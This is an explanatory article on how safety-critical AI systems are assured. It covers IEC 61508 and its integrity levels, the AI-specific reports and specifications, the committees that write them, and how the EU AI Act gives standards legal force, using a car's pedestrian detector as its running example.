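# Standards and guidelines for assuring safety-critical AI systems

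## What is a safety-critical AI system, and what does it mean to assure one?

A safety-critical system can cause death, injury or serious damage if it fails or behaves wrongly. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signalling, hospital ventilators and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Makers have to give regulators and customers reasons to believe that these systems are safe enough, and engineering standards set out what those reasons should contain. Engineers call this work assurance, and they also use the word for its result, a justified confidence that the system meets its safety claims.

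Developers have built machine learning into some of these systems, mostly since 2012, when deep neural networks suddenly improved at recognising images. These networks get their behaviour from training data, but the older standards were written for software that follows instructions from a programmer.

### A pedestrian detector

One example of a safety-critical AI system is a car that brakes by itself when a person steps into its path. A camera behind the windscreen takes ten or more pictures a second. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, outputs a set of boxes for each picture, with a score for how likely each box is to contain a person. If a score passes a threshold and the box lies in the car's path, a controller applies the brakes. A training algorithm, rather than a person, set the parameters by adjusting them step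 by step to reduce the network's errors on pictures in which people had already marked the pedestrians.

The terms for discussing such a car come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unaltered reprint of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI, reproduces the main definitions. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving car with a person ahead of it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Automatic braking is a safety function because it is meant to reduce the risk from a hazard, and functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such functions working correctly.

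The detector can miss a person, so that the car does not brake, or it can report a person where there is only a shadow, so that the car brakes hard on an open road with a lorry behind it. Lowering the detection threshold makes misses rarer but false alarms more common. No setting removes the risk, and safety engineers do not expect one to. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) counts a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in the given context. For example, the same aircraft may fly at a higher risk in military service than with paying passengers.

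The more that depends on the braking function, the higher its safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how rigorous its development must be. IEC 61508 has four levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The level doesn't depend on the technology inside the function, so *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) treats the controller as a black box at this stage and considers only the consequences if it behaves incorrectly. The paper's rule of thumb is that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it, while an autonomous driving system does need one. This rule works for a missed pedestrian, since an attentive driver may still brake, but less well for a false alarm, because a driver has very little time to override a sudden stop.

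### Numbers for hardware, rigour for software

Engineers once had the same argument about software that they now have about AI. Until the 1980s, the logic in industrial safety systems ran on electromechanical relays. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that when programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted they belonged in safety systems, because the logic was harder to follow than wiring, faults could stay hidden for years until a rare condition triggered them, and updates could introduce new ones. The IEC responded with IEC 61508, first published in 1998. The standard, now in its second edition (IEC, 2010), treats two kinds of fault differently.

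A random hardware fault, such as an image sensor dying or a memory cell flipping, occurs at an unpredictable time. Across thousands of identical parts, however, the rate of these faults is steady enough to measure and use in calculations, so IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on them. For a function that runs continuously or is needed more than once a year, the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed.

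| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average interval for one unit in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Suppose that the braking function needs SIL 2, and that the camera fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the computer 3 × 10⁻⁷ times and the brake actuator 1 × 10⁻⁷ times (the figures are invented). If any one of the three can disable the function on its own, the rates add up to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each car, which is within the SIL 2 band. At that rate, a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would together have about 240 such failures annually, most of them when nobody was in front of the car. In practice, carmakers use ISO 26262, which is adapted from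 IEC 61508 and has its own grades, but the reasoning is similar.

A systematic fault is a mistake in how a product is designed, built or operated, such as a missing requirement or a formula that mixes metres and feet. Every copy of the product carries the fault, which causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes it. Because systematic faults do not result from wear, there is no failure rate to look up, so IEC 61508 instead prescribes how rigorous development must be. Annexes to Part 3, which covers software, list development techniques and rate each one for the four safety integrity levels (SILs) as "highly recommended", "recommended", neutral or "not recommended". For instance, testing every branch of a program is recommended at the lower levels and highly recommended from SIL 3.

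The two treatments share no unit of measurement. A developer who works through the SIL 3 list has not measured how often the software fails. The standard's premise is that this much care leaves too few design faults to matter, and Lundteigen describes the goal as a negligible impact from faults that reliability calculations cannot always include. Certification does not provide a failure rate either. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes certification as an independent body checking whether the developer has met the standard's requirements. Passing that check is good evidence about safety only to the extent that the requirements suit the product.

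### Where machine learning strains the method

The prescribed techniques assume that someone specifies the behaviour, a programmer writes code to match, and testers compare the two. For the pedestrian detector, the specification itself is a problem. "Detect every pedestrian on the road" does not settle whether a person in a wheelchair, a child in a carnival costume or someone half hidden behind a pushchair counts as a pedestrian. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 uses this case to show why a safety specification for a learned model can be hard to write. As a counterexample, it notes that some existing standards for protective sensors define person detection through measurable quantities, such as a number of pixels that must return a value within a tolerance, which a developer can apply whatever the underlying technology. This works for a sensor that guards a fixed zone around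 a machine, but there is no such simple proxy for a person on a city street.

Training data substitute for whatever the specification leaves out, because the training pictures and the loss function (the formula that scores the network's errors during training) determine what the detector will do. The network cannot learn what is missing from the pictures, it learns imperfectly what they contain, and it learns wrong answers from wrong labels. Gaps in the data are hard to find by inspection because camera pictures have so many dimensions that every new picture is far from all the others when compared pixel by pixel. The National Academies' committee adds that many projects train on data collected for another purpose, so no one can state what the data cover.

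Requirements are also harder to trace in a neural network. In conventional development, an engineer can trace a hazard to a requirement, the requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and those lines to a test. This is still possible for the software library that runs the network, because programmers wrote it in the ordinary way, but not for the network's parameters. No single parameter or identifiable group of parameters implements the requirement about wheelchairs. If the developers add wheelchair pictures to the training set and retrain the network, all the parameters may change, and the detector may get worse at recognising cyclists. Conventional designers keep safety measures separate so they can verify each one on its own, but developers lose that separation with a trained network.

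Structural testing is much less useful for neural networks, for a related reason. In an ordinary program, different inputs take different branches, so a test suite that reaches every branch covers every case the programmer thought of. A typical image network runs the same arithmetic on every picture, so one photograph of an empty road may exercise nearly all the code without testing whether the network can detect pedestrians.

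The detector can also fail when nothing in it is broken. The camera, computer and software can all work as designed, and the network can still give a woman with an umbrella a score just under the threshold. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, and it doesn't fit neatly into either of the two kinds of fault in IEC 61508. Braband and Schäbe, of the train-maker Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose treating such errors as if they were random. Part of the allowed hourly rate of dangerous failures would then be assigned to the learned component, leaving only the rest for the hardware.

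They illustrate the idea with a classifier that sorts objects by a single measured value, *X*, which transfers easily to the detector. Let the scores of empty scenes follow a normal distribution with mean *m*₀ and spread *σ*₀, and the scores of scenes with a pedestrian another with mean *m*₁ and spread *σ*₁. The car brakes when the score exceeds the threshold *z*. Then

- probability of a false alarm = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*₀)/*σ*₀)
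- probability of a miss = Φ((*z* − *m*₁)/*σ*₁)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With means of 0 and 6, spreads of 1 and a threshold of 3, both errors have a probability of about 0.13 per cent. Moving the threshold down to 2 cuts misses to about 0.003 per cent and raises false alarms to 2.3 per cent.

Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the true distributions are known. Developers of a real detector have to estimate them from samples, and the estimate is only as good as the match between the samples and the road. A more fundamental objection is that a trained network is usually deterministic. The same picture gives the same score in every car of the fleet, and only a change to the design, such as retraining, will alter it. A miss is therefore a systematic failure under the definition in IEC 61508, and only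 the supply of pictures varies at random. The proposal thus depends on the claim that the test pictures represent the traffic the cars will meet, and that claim is weakest for rare scenes.

Even a well-tested neural network falls far short of the figures in the table. The National Academies' committee notes that a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, whereas critical subsystems may have to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours. It considers this gap essentially impossible to close with statistical learning alone. The comparison is rough because the first rate is per image and the second is per hour, and a pedestrian stays in view for many images. If a detector missed one image in twenty and the misses were independent, it would miss five in a row about three times in ten million. If the person's posture or clothing caused the misses, it might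 miss all five as easily as one. The real rate lies somewhere between, and driving enough hours to measure it directly is rarely practical.

A system's error rate may change after release. TR 5469 distinguishes two causes. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when winter comes or the manufacturer fits a camera with slightly different electronics. In concept drift, the correct answer changes although the inputs look the same. For example, if a machine starts to run faster, a distance from its operator that used to be safe no longer is. Small disturbances can also cause errors. Researchers have altered a picture of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice and caused a network to classify it as an ostrich. Others have misled networks with stickers on physical objects. Conventional software can also fail in conditions its designers did not foresee, but they can usually state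 which conditions they assumed. Existing networks have difficulty detecting when a new picture lies outside their training data.

Aviation's standards bodies found similar difficulties in their own gap analysis. Proposed remedies differ. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from a German project on auditing AI, argues that using a SIL to select a fixed list of measures is hardly workable for machine learning. It proposes that the developer instead write an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the measures chosen for the particular system are sufficient. Braband and Schäbe keep the SIL and its numerical target but change what goes into the calculation. The two proposals are compatible, and both require more of the assessor, who can no longer just check measures against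 a list.

### The entry on artificial intelligence in the 2010 edition

Many accounts hold that IEC 61508 already settled the matter by advising against AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), for example, reports that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above because it may compromise properties such as predictability and testability. The rating is in row 5 of Table A.2 in Part 3, which lists "NR" (not recommended) for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The entry for SIL 1 is neutral, as *AI at work* (2021) records.

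But the full title of the row is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and the explanatory text in Part 7 concerns AI that helps to forecast faults, correct them and supervise maintenance. The row was meant for systems that repair or rearrange themselves after something has gone wrong. Braband and Schäbe conclude that it does not address AI that performs the control task itself, because such AI is not a reaction to a fault. On that reading, row 5 does not apply to the pedestrian detector, but the rest of the annexes do, and their demands for traceable requirements and code coverage are the larger obstacle. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after justifying the choice and agreeing it with the assessor.

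The row may soon change. TR 5469 lists it as under review, and the IEC (2026) closed the vote on a third edition of Part 3 on 13 November 2026, though the text has not yet appeared. The new edition has a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. The IEC put Part 1 to the vote on the same timetable. That part clarifies its scope through software technology classes, which sort AI by how far known methods can assure it.

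### Standards, reports, guidance and law

The documents in this field look alike but differ greatly in authority. Four of the types below come from international standards bodies, mainly the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

| Document | Standing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | National bodies approve it by a large majority. It can contain requirements. | IEC 61508 |
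| Technical Specification (TS) | It can contain requirements, on a subject where the technology is still moving or agreement on a full standard is out of reach for now. | ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | A committee issues it quickly to meet an urgent need. It can contain requirements and has a limited life. | ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles |
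| Technical Report (TR) | It gives information and contains no requirements. | ISO/IEC TR 5469 |
| Regulator's guidance | An authority explains what evidence it expects or will accept. Other routes usually remain open. | Guidance from a medical device regulator |
| Law | It binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they follow any standard. | The EU's Machinery Directive |

A standard can mix normative text, which a developer must follow to claim conformity, with informative text, which is advice. Parts 1 to 4 of IEC 61508 are normative, and Parts 5 to 7 offer examples and methods that a developer may replace with others. A document can also be called a standard without containing any requirements. India adopted TR 5469 word for word as an Indian Standard, but the text contains no requirement that a product could meet or fail. The IEC's 2025 report on object-oriented programming also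 contains no requirements, and the consultancy Gofore (2025) points out that it does not replace the normative requirements of Part 3 of IEC 61508.

None of the first four types is law by itself, though legislators and regulators can refer to them. Professional bodies also publish guidance, which has no official force. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), states that following it may not be enough to comply with the law. It also describes what British authorities expect when the law requires a developer to demonstrate safety. For established technology, the developer normally shows that it conforms to recognised standards. Where no suitable standard exists, the developer may argue from first principles, and the IET recommends a precautionary approach if the consequences could be severe and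 the uncertainty is real.

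## Who writes the standards, and how do they fit together?

The pedestrian detector falls under three international committees: one for AI, one for functional safety in every industry, and one for the electronics of road vehicles. Aviation, medicine, railways and nuclear power have their own committees. No committee can overrule another, so their documents fit together only as far as the committees coordinate.

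### The bodies and their remits

ISO and the IEC share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 is responsible for AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42 must develop general AI standards and guide other ISO and IEC committees that apply AI in their own fields. It first met in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. By ISO's count, SC 42 had published 6 standards by December 2020. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* lists 45 published by April 2026.

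The IEC's subcommittee SC 65A, part of the committee on industrial measurement and control, is responsible for functional safety. It maintains IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels (SILs) that many industries use. For road vehicles, ISO's subcommittee TC 22/SC 32 is responsible for ISO 26262 on functional safety and ISO 21448 on functional insufficiencies.

In aviation, the European organisation EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering society, are jointly writing a standard on machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE's AI group, WG-114, is drafting it with SAE's committee G-34. WG-114 has chairs from Airbus and Thales (EUROCAE, *WG-114*). EUROCAE will publish the standard as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983.

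The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes some standards jointly with ISO and the IEC, including the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 series on assurance. Its Standards Association also runs an AI certification programme, *IEEE CertifAIEd*, which covers ethical criteria but not functional safety. UL, an American safety organisation, wrote UL 4600, a standard based on safety cases for autonomous vehicles and similar products.

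CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. Their joint committee JTC 21 writes the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. In 2022 SC 42 set up a group to look for projects to develop jointly with JTC 21. Even a finished European standard has no special legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance for organisations. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the framework under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Unlike NIST, regulators such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Food and Drug Administration can keep a product off the market. They can also publish guidance before any standard exists.

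### The layers

Documents that apply in every industry are called horizontal, and those for one sector are called vertical. The table gives the main examples and their status in December 2026.

| Layer | Document | Sector | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safety standard | IEC 61508 | All | 2010 edition in force; final votes on the third edition closed in November 2026 |
| General AI standards and guidance | ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems | All | Published in 2023 |
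| | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | All | Version 1.0 in use |
| Bridge between AI and functional safety | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All | Published in January 2024 |
| | ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All | Draft; comments on Part 3 closed in April 2026 |
| Sector standards | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published |
| | UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles | Published |
| | ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft; EUROCAE's target is 31 December 2026 |
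| | IEC 62061 | Machinery | Updated in March 2026 |
| | EN 50129 | Railways | Published |
| | IEC 61513 | Nuclear plants | Third edition published in 2026 |
| Regulator's guidance | EASA's AI concept paper | Aviation | Issue 3 released for comment |
| Law | EU AI Act | Many | Adopted in 2024; duties apply in stages |

The bridging layer is the least complete. TR 5469 is only informative. TS 22440 will set the requirements, but ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety applications, still listed it as a draft in June 2026.

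### How one document depends on another

A normative reference is the strictest link between standards because it makes one document part of another's requirements. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 depends on TS 22440 in a similar way. According to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, BSI's British public-comment page for the draft, IEC 61508 applies on its own to AI in the first of its software technology classes, while AI in class II must also meet the requirements in TS 22440. TS 22440 in turn depends on other standards, since DIN, the German standards body, describes it as a document for use with the applicable functional safety standards. If the third edition is published before TS 22440, developers of class II systems will have to wait for the rest of their requirements.

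Sector committees also adapt general standards. IEC 61508 is a "basic safety publication", so one of its main purposes is to help other committees write standards for their own fields. It also applies directly where no sector standard exists. Part 1 defines the SILs but doesn't specify which level a particular industrial risk requires, because that decision depends on detailed knowledge of the application. Machinery specialists, for example, work from IEC 62061, which also uses SILs.

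A sector standard can have the same gaps as the standard it is based on. Pavlitska et al. (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, checked which standards address five limitations of neural networks, such as poor generalisation and lack of robustness, and marked none of the five as covered by ISO 26262. The car industry responded with a supplement, ISO/PAS 8800, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The maker of the pedestrian detector therefore has to work with all three.

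Developers can tailor a standard's process to a single project. The nuclear standard, *IEC 61513* (Standards Norway, 2026), sets out a life cycle for control systems, but a developer may follow a different one that still satisfies the requirements. IEC 61508 likewise allows exemptions for systems of low complexity. Tailoring avoids unnecessary work, but the assessor must then judge whether the developer has removed something important.

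Committees coordinate through liaisons, which mainly give one committee access to another's documents. ISO's page for SC 42 lists liaisons with committees for road vehicles, railways, medical equipment, machinery and nuclear plants, and with outside bodies including EUROCAE, IEEE and the European Commission. Access is not always mutual. SC 65A can read SC 42's documents, but the list of committees whose documents SC 42 can read includes SC 65A's parent committee and not SC 65A itself. For TS 22440, the two subcommittees went further and formed a joint working group, which BSI presents as a way to combine the expertise of AI and functional safety specialists.

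### From proposal to standard

An ISO or IEC standard begins as a proposal, which the committee's national members vote on. If they accept it, a working group of experts writes the text. The experts usually join through a national body. In the UK, for instance, The 61508 Association, an industry group, nominates members to the BSI subcommittee that deals with IEC 61508 (*Standards Development*).

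The working group's text then goes to the national bodies as a committee draft for comment. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft International Standard, which needs the approval of at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2025). The final draft must meet the same threshold. The IEC has similar stages under slightly different names. Technical reports and specifications skip some of these votes. EUROCAE, SAE, IEEE and UL don't vote by country, and their drafts depend more directly on the companies and individual engineers who take part.

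The third edition of IEC 61508 shows how long the full route can take. The committee draft came out at the start of October 2022 and was open for comment into January 2023. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, told a mailing list of safety engineers that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy". The next ballot, which lasted 12 weeks, did not begin until 14 February 2025, according to Genorma's *prEN IEC 61508-1* (2025). The final draft of Part 2, on hardware, was ready by 29 May 2026, according to DPS's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, an Albanian catalogue entry. The final vote closed in November, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027. By then the second edition, which predates the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, will have been in force for about 17 years.

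Documents with less authority can also take years to produce. SC 42 approved the project for TR 5469 in April 2020, the ISO/IEC vote on the final draft ran from October to December 2023, and publication followed in January 2024, almost four years after approval. SC 42 agreed to put the proposal for TS 22440 to a vote in April 2023, and Genorma lists Part 1 as registered as a project in May 2024. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, from the Serbian standards institute, shows that the comment period on the draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026.

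ISO sets target times for developing standards. In ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination New work items* (2026), an SC 42 proposal on how to describe an AI system for conformity assessment is on a 36-month track, during which a carmaker could retrain its detector dozens of times.

### China's part in the drafting

Each country has one vote, however many experts it sends, but the experts who edit a draft and chair its working group have more influence over the wording. China has increased its share of this work. In November 2026 its market regulator said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are general and 49 are for particular sectors. Economic Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) adds that nearly 400 Chinese experts are registered for AI work in ISO and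 the IEC, several as project editors. In October 2020, only one of the editors SC 42 reappointed for eleven projects was from China.

The total of 78 is larger than SC 42's entire published output, so it must include work in other committees, unfinished drafts or both. The sectors the regulator highlighted, such as smart cities, logistics and water management, overlap little with the safety standards in the table. In SC 42 itself, a Chinese convener led one of the five main working groups in November 2024, while the chair and committee manager were American.

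China's clearest contribution to this field is ISO/IEC 5259-4, on managing the quality of data for machine learning. Economic Daily quotes a Chinese standards official as saying that EU bodies have adopted it as a technical reference for assessing compliance. People's Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) makes a similar claim. Neither newspaper names the bodies. A technical reference is also much weaker than a harmonised standard that gives a presumption of conformity.

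### What has changed since 2020

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., February 2020) reports on TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on self-driving vehicles. It includes a review of the standards then available for robots and autonomous systems, which provides a baseline for all this activity. SC 42 had published little except standards on big data. Its AI standards on risk management and governance and its overview of trustworthiness were still in preparation. UL 4600 was out for ballot, and ISO 21448 existed only as a preliminary specification. The review made three recommendations.

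One was to minimise duplicated work, because duplication leads to inconsistency. The review's main example was risk management. ISO's committee TC 262 already covered the subject, the software engineers in JTC 1 had published their own standard, and SC 42 was planning another. SC 42 went ahead and published ISO/IEC 23894 in 2023, though it limited the conflict by building on TC 262's general standard, ISO 31000. Other documents have since added to the overlap. ISO/IEC 42001 has its own requirements for risk assessment, NIST has its framework, and *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) reported that JTC 21 was preparing checklists for AI risk management. By August 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) had proposed a single taxonomy to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act.

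Some of this overlap is harmless, because the documents have different purposes. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular product may be sold. Inconsistent vocabulary is a bigger problem. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include a missed sales target or a better result than expected, whereas risk in IEC 61508 concerns only harm. A company that uses one risk register for both standards can easily confuse the two meanings.

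Bloomfield and colleagues also saw a possible duplication between SC 42's work on trustworthiness and the work of the IEC's dependability committee, TC 56. Dependability is the ability to perform as and when required. It can include safety and security, which also appear in most definitions of trustworthy AI. The two committees remain separate. TC 56 can read SC 42's documents, but ISO's list of committees whose documents SC 42 can read does not include TC 56. SC 42 and TC 262 can read each other's documents.

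The review also called for an authoritative introductory guide. Software companies were entering the market without the experience of traditional manufacturers, and the review warned that they might concentrate on what they were good at and miss the basics of safety. TR 5469 and the IET's 2024 guidance meet part of this need, but they cover AI in functional safety, not autonomous systems as a whole. No standards body appears to have produced a single guide to the whole area. Cost is also an obstacle for newcomers. IEC (2026) charges 840 Swiss francs for the machinery standard alone, although SC 42 supported a request in 2023 to make its AI terminology standard free.

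The last recommendation was to prioritize the problems that general standards could not solve, including the testing of machine learning, human factors, training data and systems that adapt. The project had met the testing problem in its own laboratory, where the neural network that detected obstacles for its test vehicle, a golf cart, often classified a panel with a printed car on it as a bed. The project's fully virtual simulation had not revealed this.

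Committees have made the most visible progress on data, with the ISO/IEC 5259 series, and have also published methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Work on human factors has taken longer. SC 42 agreed to put a proposal on human oversight to a vote only in 2023, and EUROCAE's report on human factors in aviation AI is still a draft. EUROCAE does not plan to publish its analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until June 2027.

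## How does a voluntary standard acquire legal force in the European Union?

The committees described so far cannot force a manufacturer to follow their documents, and EU law also leaves standards voluntary. But EU law gives companies a strong reason to use some of them. If a product follows a standard that the European Commission has approved for the purpose, authorities start by assuming that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard.

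### From legal requirement to citation

In much of EU product law since 1985, legislators have written "essential requirements", which state a result, and standards bodies have supplied the technical detail. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no figures, so a developer can't tell from the Act how many errors are acceptable or how to count them.

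The European Commission described the procedure in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of the three recognised standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI. It sent CEN and CENELEC a request for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was adopted, and replaced it in 2025 with one for the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The two bodies must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

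Their joint committee, JTC 21, then drafts the standards. Seven Commission officials take part as observers and explain the law to the experts, but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment, and the national standards bodies vote on the text. If they approve it, each must publish it unaltered as a national standard.

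The Commission checks the finished standard against a list of criteria. The standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the competence or resources of the company. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference (the number and title, not the text) in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins when the reference is published.

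The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions. In a decision on radio equipment, it withheld the presumption of conformity from one clause of a standard where a manufacturer applied it with performance criteria that nobody could verify objectively. A clause that let a pedestrian detector pass because test drivers found the vehicle's braking satisfactory would have the same defect. After the Commission cites a standard, member states and the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

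### Working without a cited standard

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. A provider can always show compliance directly, by explaining in its technical documentation how the system meets each requirement and providing evidence. It can draw on an international standard or an unfinished European draft, but neither gives a presumption of conformity, so an assessor can ask the provider to justify every choice.

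Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which give the same presumption as a cited standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said it might publish guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime.

The lack of a cited standard can also cost a manufacturer money. Some product laws, including the EU's rules on toys, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it must pay a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that manufacturers keep this choice when the product contains a high-risk AI system.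 But Article 43(3) of the Act requires them to have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements. If those standards and specifications are incomplete when the rules start to apply, manufacturers will need an outside assessment.

### Which safety components are high-risk

The Act's technical requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system inside a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product must undergo third-party assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. An AI system that is itself such a product, for example diagnostic software, can also be high-risk. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of electricity and water.

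The amended Act defines a safety component as a component of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function for it, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety or property. A component fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. In a recital (explanatory text before the articles of an EU law), the European Parliament and Council list purposes that do not count as safety functions on their own: user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience and quality control unrelated to safety.

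A lift might have two AI functions. One uses a camera to detect a person in the doorway and stop the doors from closing. It is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. The other predicts demand and sends empty lifts to the busiest floors. This is not a safety component, because it serves to make the service more efficient, and if it fails, people wait longer.

A third function, using a neural network to control the motor for a smoother ride, would be harder to classify. Its purpose is comfort, which the recital does not count as a safety function, but a malfunction might stop the lift so abruptly that passengers fall. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows that the definition still covers components whose failure endangers people. A provider therefore cannot take a dangerous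 component out of the high-risk class just by describing its purpose as convenience.

The words "failure or malfunctioning" are also hard to apply to machine learning. The motor controller might jolt the lift under an unusual load while working exactly as its developers trained it, which safety engineers would call a functional insufficiency. The Act does not define "failure", so a provider could argue that nothing had failed. The maker of the door detector couldn't rely on this argument, because the detector's purpose is to prevent injury.

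### Section A, Section B and the new dates

For AI in products, the main legal difference is whether the law covering the product is listed in Section A or Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The Act applies directly to products under Section A laws, alongside those laws. For products under Section B laws, the AI requirements have to be added through the sector's own rules.

| Group | How the AI requirements reach the product | Date |
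|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply | The AI Act applies directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices and lifts | The AI Act applies directly, alongside the product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, which moved from Section A to Section B in 2026 | The Commission amends the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
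| Other products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft | The EU adds requirements to each sector's law | No common date |

A company that makes AI for diagnosing disease must therefore satisfy both the medical device rules and the AI Act. The Act lets it use one risk management process and one quality system for both laws. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission may also limit a duty in the AI Act where a Section A law already has a matching duty that gives equivalent or higher protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the legislators.

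Different rules apply to the pedestrian detector because cars come under Section B. Article 6(1) can classify it as high-risk, but almost none of the usual high-risk duties apply to its maker. The exceptions are a new article on testing in real-world conditions and the Act's closing articles, several of which amend the sector laws. These amendments require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for vehicles, aircraft or trains. The European Parliament and Council expect the sector laws to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". EASA has already proposed how to do this for aviation.

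Machinery makers had objected to two overlapping regimes, and the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B. To avoid a gap in protection, it also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the essential requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The additions must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission cites AI standards for machinery, manufacturers may rely on those it has cited for the AI Act.

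The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council postponed them mainly because the national authorities and the standards, which are nominally voluntary, were not ready.

Older systems may be exempt from the requirements for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it may keep selling identical units afterwards. A significant change to the design ends this exemption. Machine learning makes it hard to decide what counts as a significant design change, because retraining a network can change its behaviour without changing the camera, the computer or the program code.

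### EN 18286, the first standard for the Act

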